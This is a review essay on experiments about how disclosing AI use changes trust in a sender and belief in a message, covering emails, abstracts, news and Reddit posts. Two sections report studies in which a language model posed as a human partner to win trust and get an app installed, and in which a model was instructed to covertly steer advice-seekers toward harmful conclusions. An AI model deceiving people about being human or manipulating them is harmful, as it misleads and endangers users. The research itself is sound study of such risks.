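*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes mixed results on how AI disclosure affects readers. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, especially if the human was described as an expert. In another, disclosing the use of AI made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality. In a third, readers who learned that AI had given some advice considered its source less competent, but they rated the advice just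 as highly and were as willing to use and share it.

Small studies often find no significant effect, and it is easy to read too much into that. Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, showed 26 people, mostly students, 18 messages with a label saying AI had helped, a label saying it hadn't, or no label. The labels made no significant difference to how positive, clear or effective the messages seemed. But messages labelled as written with AI help scored 0.33 points lower for clarity, on a scale of 0 to 10, than those labelled as written without it, and the data are compatible with a gap of more than 0.8. Diamond didn't ask about the sender, so people may have found the messages clear and still thought less of the sender.

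### One message, two judgements

In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) measured opinions of the sender and use of the information in the same experiment. The 547 participants read a work email or a social media post in which a sender called JT argued for remote work. Each participant then learned that JT had either written it alone, used a tool such as ChatGPT to refine and present the ideas, or let the tool write everything without oversight.

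On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy JT seemed, and how likely they would be to use the information in forming their own opinion, which the researchers call knowledge uptake. The changes in the table are in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

| | JT's trustworthiness | Change (SD) | Use of the information | Change (SD) |
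|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post, JT alone | 5.59 | | 5.20 | |
| Post, JT with AI | 4.80 | −0.71 | 4.74 | −0.28 |
| Post, AI alone | 4.15 | −1.30 | 4.30 | −0.54 |
| Email, JT alone | 5.53 | | 5.55 | |
| Email, JT with AI | 5.38 | −0.15 | 5.46 | −0.07 |
| Email, AI alone | 4.11 | −1.42 | 4.23 | −1.07 |

When JT got help from AI, readers rated JT as less trustworthy and were less willing to use the information, but the drop in trustworthiness was larger. When the emails and posts were combined, only the drop in trustworthiness was significant.

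Part of this difference may arise because a single question gives noisier answers than a set of five, and noise makes a change look smaller in standard deviations. Noise could explain the whole difference in the posts only if it made up more than four-fifths of the variation in answers about the information, which is hardly plausible. For the email that AI wrote alone, less than half would be enough, so trust and uptake may have fallen equally there.

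The text was also an opinion on a subject most people already have a view about. One participant said that the post expressed exactly what they felt and knew to be true. Readers like this didn't need to take JT's word for anything, so we can't learn much from their answers about whether they would believe JT on an unfamiliar matter.

The email results fit what Holton's account implies. JT lost almost nothing by getting help with an email but a great deal by sending one without oversight, and JT stood behind the words only in the first case. But AI also wrote more of the text in the second case, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The results for posts fit less well, because JT lost a good deal even for using AI to refine JT's own ideas. Some participants thought social media posts in particular should come "from the heart".

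The researchers also asked about disclosure in general. Participants thought it was important, rating it 5.4 out of 7, but they expected to feel about neutral on seeing that someone had used AI to help write a text. Their prediction was fairly accurate for emails but poor for posts.

Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025) studied persuasion in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*. They analysed answers from 232 office workers who read email exchanges at a fictional London marketing agency, in which one employee asked another for advice. For half of the participants, each reply ended with the words "Edited by ChatGPT", although people had written all of the emails. The researchers also varied whether the adviser was reliable and whether the argument rested on evidence or opinion. Before and after reading, participants estimated the chance that the employee would follow the advice.

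Participants who saw the ChatGPT label raised their estimates by about 7 points less than those who didn't. A reliable adviser increased the shift by about 21 points and a strong argument by about 19, so the label reduced the adviser's influence about a third as much as unreliability did. The effects of reliability and argument strength were just as large with the label as without it, which suggests that participants who saw the label still took both into account.

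The researchers compared the estimates with a Bayesian model, which calculates how far a rational person should change their mind given the reliability of the source and the strength of the argument. Its predictions accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation both with and without the label. This is limited evidence that the model captures reactions to AI, because the comparison used a regression, which would fit just as well if the label lowered every estimate by the same amount.

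Another problem is that participants predicted what a fictional colleague would do, so they may have reported the prejudice against AI they expect in other people instead of their own beliefs. The researchers described some advisers as more reliable than others, but they didn't measure whether the label itself changed opinions of the adviser.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed abstracts of research papers to readers with more expertise, 69 people with a background in machine learning. Each paper had its original abstract, a version edited by a small language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. They told some readers which was which and had the others guess. Those who guessed did no better than chance and identified only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts.

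On a scale from −2 to 2, informed readers gave average trust scores of 0.83 to edited abstracts, 0.78 to human ones and 0.54 to AI-written ones. Readers who had to guess gave scores between 0.28 and 0.51. When informed readers chose among the three versions, they picked the edited one 55 per cent of the time.

The researchers suggest that openness about AI may matter more to trust than whether anyone used it. That would contradict Schilke and Reimann, but the evidence is weak. The informed readers and the guessers were different people, and the paper reports which scores differ from zero, not whether the two groups differ from each other. The trust questions are also mostly about the text. They cover the abstract's plausibility and quality and the reader's trust in the research, but not whether the authors seem honest. Readers may well approve of an edited abstract but think a little less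 of the scientist who needed the help. Akpinar and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Irene Rae in which readers trusted a text equally whatever its label, but thought creators who used AI were less qualified and less hard-working.

Prajod and colleagues recorded decisions as well as ratings. They recruited 40 people to read short news articles at a research institute and excluded six who had missed a disclosure. AI had helped to write every article. All participants first read four articles with no disclosure. In two later sessions, 16 of them saw a one-line notice about AI on each article, and 18 saw a detailed notice that described AI's tasks, said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

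| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The researchers call the rating a measure of trust, but readers rated whether an article was fair, unbiased and accurate, which is closer to belief. These ratings hardly changed, except that detailed notices lowered them for lifestyle articles. Willingness to subscribe to the fictional outlet fell much more, especially after detailed notices on articles that AI had largely written. With so few readers, the overall drop from 50 to 28 per cent just missed statistical significance. The session without disclosures always came first, so readers may also have tired of the articles by the end.

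In interviews, 20 participants gave lack of trust as a reason for not subscribing, and 12 mentioned AI. Checking a source used up a token from what participants thought was a limited supply, and their most common reason for doing it was interest in the topic, which 22 mentioned, while 19 mentioned trust. This difference makes sense because a subscriber relies on an outlet for articles that nobody has written yet, and can judge them only by their opinion of the outlet. A reader who checks a source can believe the story whatever they think of the outlet, as Hardin did with facts from hobbyists' websites.

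### Why the sender usually loses more than the text

Most of these results show that disclosing AI use lowers opinions of the person who used it, often substantially, and lowers belief in the text by less or not at all. The clearest exception is headlines, which readers doubted because of an AI label. Emails with no human oversight are another, since trust and use of the information both fell substantially.

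One explanation is that a host who lets AI write a profile seems to have made little effort, which reflects badly on the host without making the profile false. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because a teacher who hands the grading to a human assistant saves just as much work, and students minded AI grading more. Also, only about 2 per cent of the comments called JT or the use of AI lazy, while 13 per cent complained of insincerity or inauthenticity.

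Legitimacy explains more of the results. It accounts for the result with the teaching assistant, since students are used to assistants who grade, and for the hosts who lost no trust when everyone on the site used the same AI system. It may also explain why getting help with an email hurt JT less than getting help with a personal post, and why machine-learning experts, all of whom had used language models themselves, accepted a model editing an abstract. But unless researchers measure what people consider proper before showing them the message, they can attribute almost any pattern to legitimacy.

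If readers assume that AI did everything, telling them about human involvement should reduce the penalty, and it did for JT's emails. But in the news study, readers who saw detailed notices promising human review were the least willing to subscribe. Perhaps a long notice draws attention to AI more than it reassures readers. Still, two-thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed version.

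These experiments don't consistently show that people are more careful about AI when the stakes are higher. Sahebi and colleagues expected messages at work to have greater consequences than social media posts, yet AI help harmed JT less at work. In the news study, detailed notices lowered the ratings of lifestyle articles but not political ones, although readers checked political sources more often. Prajod and colleagues describe another experiment with the opposite result, in which AI labels made people less willing to share news only when it was political. The stakes were tiny in any case, since only the trust game put readers' own money at risk, and they could lose at most 20p a round.

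How much a loss of trust in the sender lowers belief in the text may depend most on whether readers have other reasons to believe it. Suppose Martin thinks the quarterly report is equally likely to be ready or not. Ruth then emails him that it is ready, and he considers that email four times as likely if the report is ready as if it isn't, so he becomes 80 per cent sure. If he learns that AI drafted the email and now considers it only twice as likely, he is 67 per cent sure. But suppose he has also seen what looks like a finished file, which he considers 20 times as likely if the report is ready. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply, and his confidence falls only from 98.8 to 97.6 per cent, although his trust in Ruth has dropped by the same amount.

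This would explain why labels hurt headlines more than they hurt arguments full of statistics. It also fits a news experiment that Prajod and colleagues summarise, in which readers trusted articles with an AI label less, even though they judged them accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced the loss of trust.

The emails that Karabelnicoff and Madsen studied seem to count against it, because the ChatGPT label weakened strong arguments as much as weak ones. But the strong arguments were strong because the adviser cited data, and participants couldn't look the data up. A reader who doubts that the sender checked a statistic has little reason to believe it. A better test would let some recipients check the data themselves.

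## Longer conversations and evidence from everyday use

In most of the experiments on labels, participants judged a message or two from a stranger they would never deal with again. People who message someone every day for a week have more evidence to judge by and more to lose. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could win the kind of trust that romance fraudsters exploit. They had 22 people, mostly from one university's community, message two partners every day for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day each. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human. In fact, one was a person who worked at the university, and the other was a language model posing as a person with an invented name, job and family.

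### A week with two partners

At the end of the week, participants rated both partners on several trust scales, and the AI partner scored higher on every one. The table gives its average lead, calculated from the published p-values and expressed in standard deviations of the difference between a participant's two ratings.

| Scale | What one of its statements says | AI partner's lead (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
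| Emotional trust | The partner would never use my hurt feelings against me | 0.69 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Talking to the partner made me feel less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | The partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust online | I was comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Average of all four | | 0.64 | 0.007 |

These statements are a closer measure of trust than ratings of how trustworthy a stranger in a video seems. Several are about what the partner would do with a secret or a promise, which is the kind of expectation Hardin had in mind, but none is about whether the participant would feel betrayed.

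On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Ten of the 22 (46 per cent) did so for the AI partner and four (18 per cent) for the human one. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.03), but if one of them refused the AI, p would rise to 0.07. The requests also differed, as the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app that its character had mentioned two days earlier.

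Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI partner. One called it a very good listener, and another said its company was "almost addictive". The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they may have been less attentive. The study therefore shows that a tireless AI can win more trust than busy people, but not that AI generally wins more trust than people do. On Hardin's account, neither partner gave participants much reason for trust, since everyone knew the conversations would end after a week. But participants also knew their partners belonged to the study team, so some who installed an app may have been trusting the university.

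Some participants briefly suspected the AI partner, usually because it knew so much. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. Trust and belief supported each other here, because believing the excuse let the participant keep trusting the partner. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. The result also fits Levine's idea that suspicion needs a trigger, although choosing between two candidates is much easier than spotting an AI unprompted.

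### Trusting someone who does not exist

Women in the study exchanged messages with "Jairam", a software engineer in his early thirties, and men with "Ananya", a social media consultant. After learning that neither person existed, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Her comment raises the question of whether she had misplaced her trust or had not trusted anyone.

As Holton defines trust, a person can trust someone who doesn't exist, just as a child can fear a burglar who isn't there. The participant relied on Jairam to be who he said he was, and was presumably ready to feel hurt if he let her down. On Hardin's account, she falsely believed that someone valued their friendship enough to consider her interests. Both accounts therefore suggest that she misplaced her trust.

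There is also a practical reason to say that she trusted Jairam, even though he wasn't real. If she installed the app because she trusted him, her trust explains what she did just as well as it would if he had been real. If trust required a real person, we would need a different explanation for identical behaviour, and she could never tell from her own thoughts and feelings whether she trusted somebody.

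She seems to have lacked a relationship with Jairam rather than trust in him. She had the attitude of someone in a friendship, but Jairam did not exist, so he could not accept her trust and then break it, as a dishonest man could. The argument that she trusted no one starts from this difference.

Even if people can trust software, saying that she trusted the software sending the messages describes her badly. She thought it was a man, and would not have confided in it if she had known what it was.

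She could resent the researchers, because they had told her that she would be talking to two people and she had taken their word for it. Although an ethics board had approved the deception and the researchers explained it afterwards, they let her down in a way that Jairam could not. If a fraudster had set up the same program, she could resent the fraudster, although she had never trusted him and might not know his name.

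### When an adviser's aims come to light

The participants who trusted Jairam did not know that he was software, but people can also know that they are talking to AI without knowing what it is steering them towards. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask an AI model for advice on a subject chosen from a short list. The researchers had instructed the model to steer each participant towards a harmful conclusion without revealing this aim. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take large risks.

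For 238 of the participants, the screen began marking replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure after the model's third reply. These participants could click to see which phrase applied the pressure and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window. The scales in the table run from 1 to 7, except in the last row.

| | Tactics hidden | Tactics exposed | Difference (SD) |
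|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| The adviser was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| The adviser was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 | −0.68 |
| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |
| Movement towards the harmful conclusion, on a 100-point scale | 15.3 | 3.3 | −0.50 |

Participants lowered their opinion of the adviser's intentions more than their plans to use its advice, which looks like the split in the video experiment. But here, participants also believed the claim less when the tactics were exposed. When the tactics stayed hidden, the conversation raised the average participant's belief in the harmful conclusion from about 37 to 53 out of 100. When the screen exposed them, belief rose only from about 36 to 39. Exposure therefore removed 78 per cent of the model's influence, a much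 larger reduction than half a standard deviation suggests.

The result fits Hardin's account. An avatar is little evidence of whether a story is true, but a hidden aim is a reason to doubt advice that serves it. However, the screen both revealed the aim and pointed out the phrases used to promote it, so belief may have fallen because participants distrusted the adviser or because they noticed weak arguments. Telling some participants only about the aim would help separate these explanations.

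Smith and colleagues suggest that participants did not necessarily think the adviser less competent, only less trustworthy in how it used its competence. That is hard to reconcile with the full-point drop in its capability rating, especially since manipulating people skilfully takes capability. Perhaps participants took "capable" to mean capable of giving good advice, or perhaps a low opinion of someone's motives lowers people's opinion of everything else about them.

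To find out whether people used the advice, the researchers asked only whether they planned to act on at least some of it, and someone who meant to follow one sensible tip could agree. Participants' behaviour during the conversation is more informative. Even with the tactics exposed, they went along with the adviser in about 40 per cent of their messages. They disputed its advice about six times as often as they challenged its motives, and only 13 of their 1,927 messages expressed anger or contempt. People who resented the adviser as they would a dishonest friend would probably have said more about its motives. But participants had to send at least seven messages to finish the study, so they could not leave early, as distrustful people often do.

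The researchers told everyone about the hidden aim at the end. People who had seen an ordinary chat window learned of it only then, and their intention to use the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63. That was still well above the 2.81 that the others gave after the same explanation. The researchers didn't ask whether finding out late made people feel more betrayed.

The warnings were also unusually accurate, because they came from the model's record of the tactics it had chosen. When the researchers used a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of human judges. Everyday users would have to rely on much less dependable warnings or their own suspicions.

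### Complaints about accuracy

When people discuss AI tools without a researcher prompting them, they talk mainly about whether the tools work. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 230,000 Reddit posts from 39 forums between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample of the posts, and language models then labelled the whole collection. Of all the posts, 31 per cent expressed trust, 26 per cent distrust, 1 per cent both and 41 per cent neither. Competence came up in about 95 per cent of the posts that expressed trust, and integrity in about 11 per cent, though the integrity figure is rough because the models were poor at recognising it. Unreliability came up in about 88 per cent of the posts that expressed distrust, and malice in about 16 per cent.

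Much of this is not trust in either philosopher's sense. One post classified as trust is by someone who loves having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if to a medieval noble. In another, classified as distrust, the writer complains that GPT-4 has become slow and keeps returning errors, and sounds annoyed in the way one might be with a broken alarm clock. The posts also concern the tools, not the people who write with them, so they can't show whether anyone would think less of a colleague for using ChatGPT. Reddit's users are also younger and keener on technology than most people.

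Accuracy matters much less when people suspect that AI has written something under a person's name. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews from a sample of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews as suspecting AI authorship, but two of them made no such claim. Of the other 36, only two relied mainly on factual errors. Eight cited the style of the prose, seven cited shallow content, four cited poor writing, and seven gave no evidence.

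As with the hosts' profiles, readers may often suspect AI because they already dislike what they have read. Two reviewers blamed AI for books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallowness, 13 per cent of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4 per cent of those for books about history, self-help or gardening.

Suspicion did not seem to hurt sales rank either, since accused books ranked no lower than others. The most frequently accused book averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, though half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews said that AI had written it. Every book in the sample was a bestseller, however, so a book that suspicion had ruined would not have been included. The reviews came only from people who chose to write them, and Dibia collected mainly the critical reviews that Amazon displayed first, so readers who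 suspected AI and didn't mind are largely missing. The reviews also don't show whether readers believed what the books said, since someone can call a gardening book machine-written and still follow its advice on pruning.

### Effort and the sense of being addressed

Farooq and colleagues' interviews in Punjab show most clearly how someone might lose trust in a person without doubting what they say. Several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes, even though the quizzes had answer keys and the teachers therefore had little reason to fear wrong marks. They expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own work, and one thought students would conclude that a teacher who admitted using AI did not work hard. A student could accept a mark of seven out of ten as correct and still feel that the teacher hadn't put in the effort.

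Personal messages raised a different worry. One teacher would tell students that AI had helped with assessment, but not that it had helped with welcome notes or remarks meant to show that he cared. Another expected that parents who discovered that AI had written the school's messages would conclude that the school did not care about their child. Such parents might still believe every fact in the messages, but they would no longer feel that somebody at the school had been thinking about their child when writing them.

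Similarly, three of the 36 book reviewers doubted that the author existed. One of them, reviewing a gardening guide, also said that its photographs showed the wrong plants, so that complaint concerned both the author and the book's accuracy. Another had read many books and articles by a well-known author and thought that her new handbook didn't read like her at all. That reader seems to have wanted to hear from her in particular, so accurate advice from anyone else would not have been enough.

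Yet the participants who messaged Jairam felt that someone was listening when nobody was. People can wrongly sense that someone is addressing them, just as they can trust someone who does not exist. The teachers expected parents to mind finding out.

The one student whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed would accept feedback in AI's wording if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but not feedback that the teacher had pasted in unread. Discovering hidden AI use would be a reason to seek help from someone else, though not to stop learning. Seeking help elsewhere is a decision about whom to rely on in future, and Hardin would recognise it as a loss of trust. It does not show whether the student would still believe the feedback already received.

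One student can't represent the rest, and the researchers interviewed no parents. The 13 teachers were mostly predicting how others would react to two invented situations, a teacher using AI to draft essay comments and a teacher using it to help mark a quiz. They also disagreed. One would always tell students about AI because they already recognised its prose, while another expected students to assume that AI had written everything and that the feedback wouldn't help them improve.
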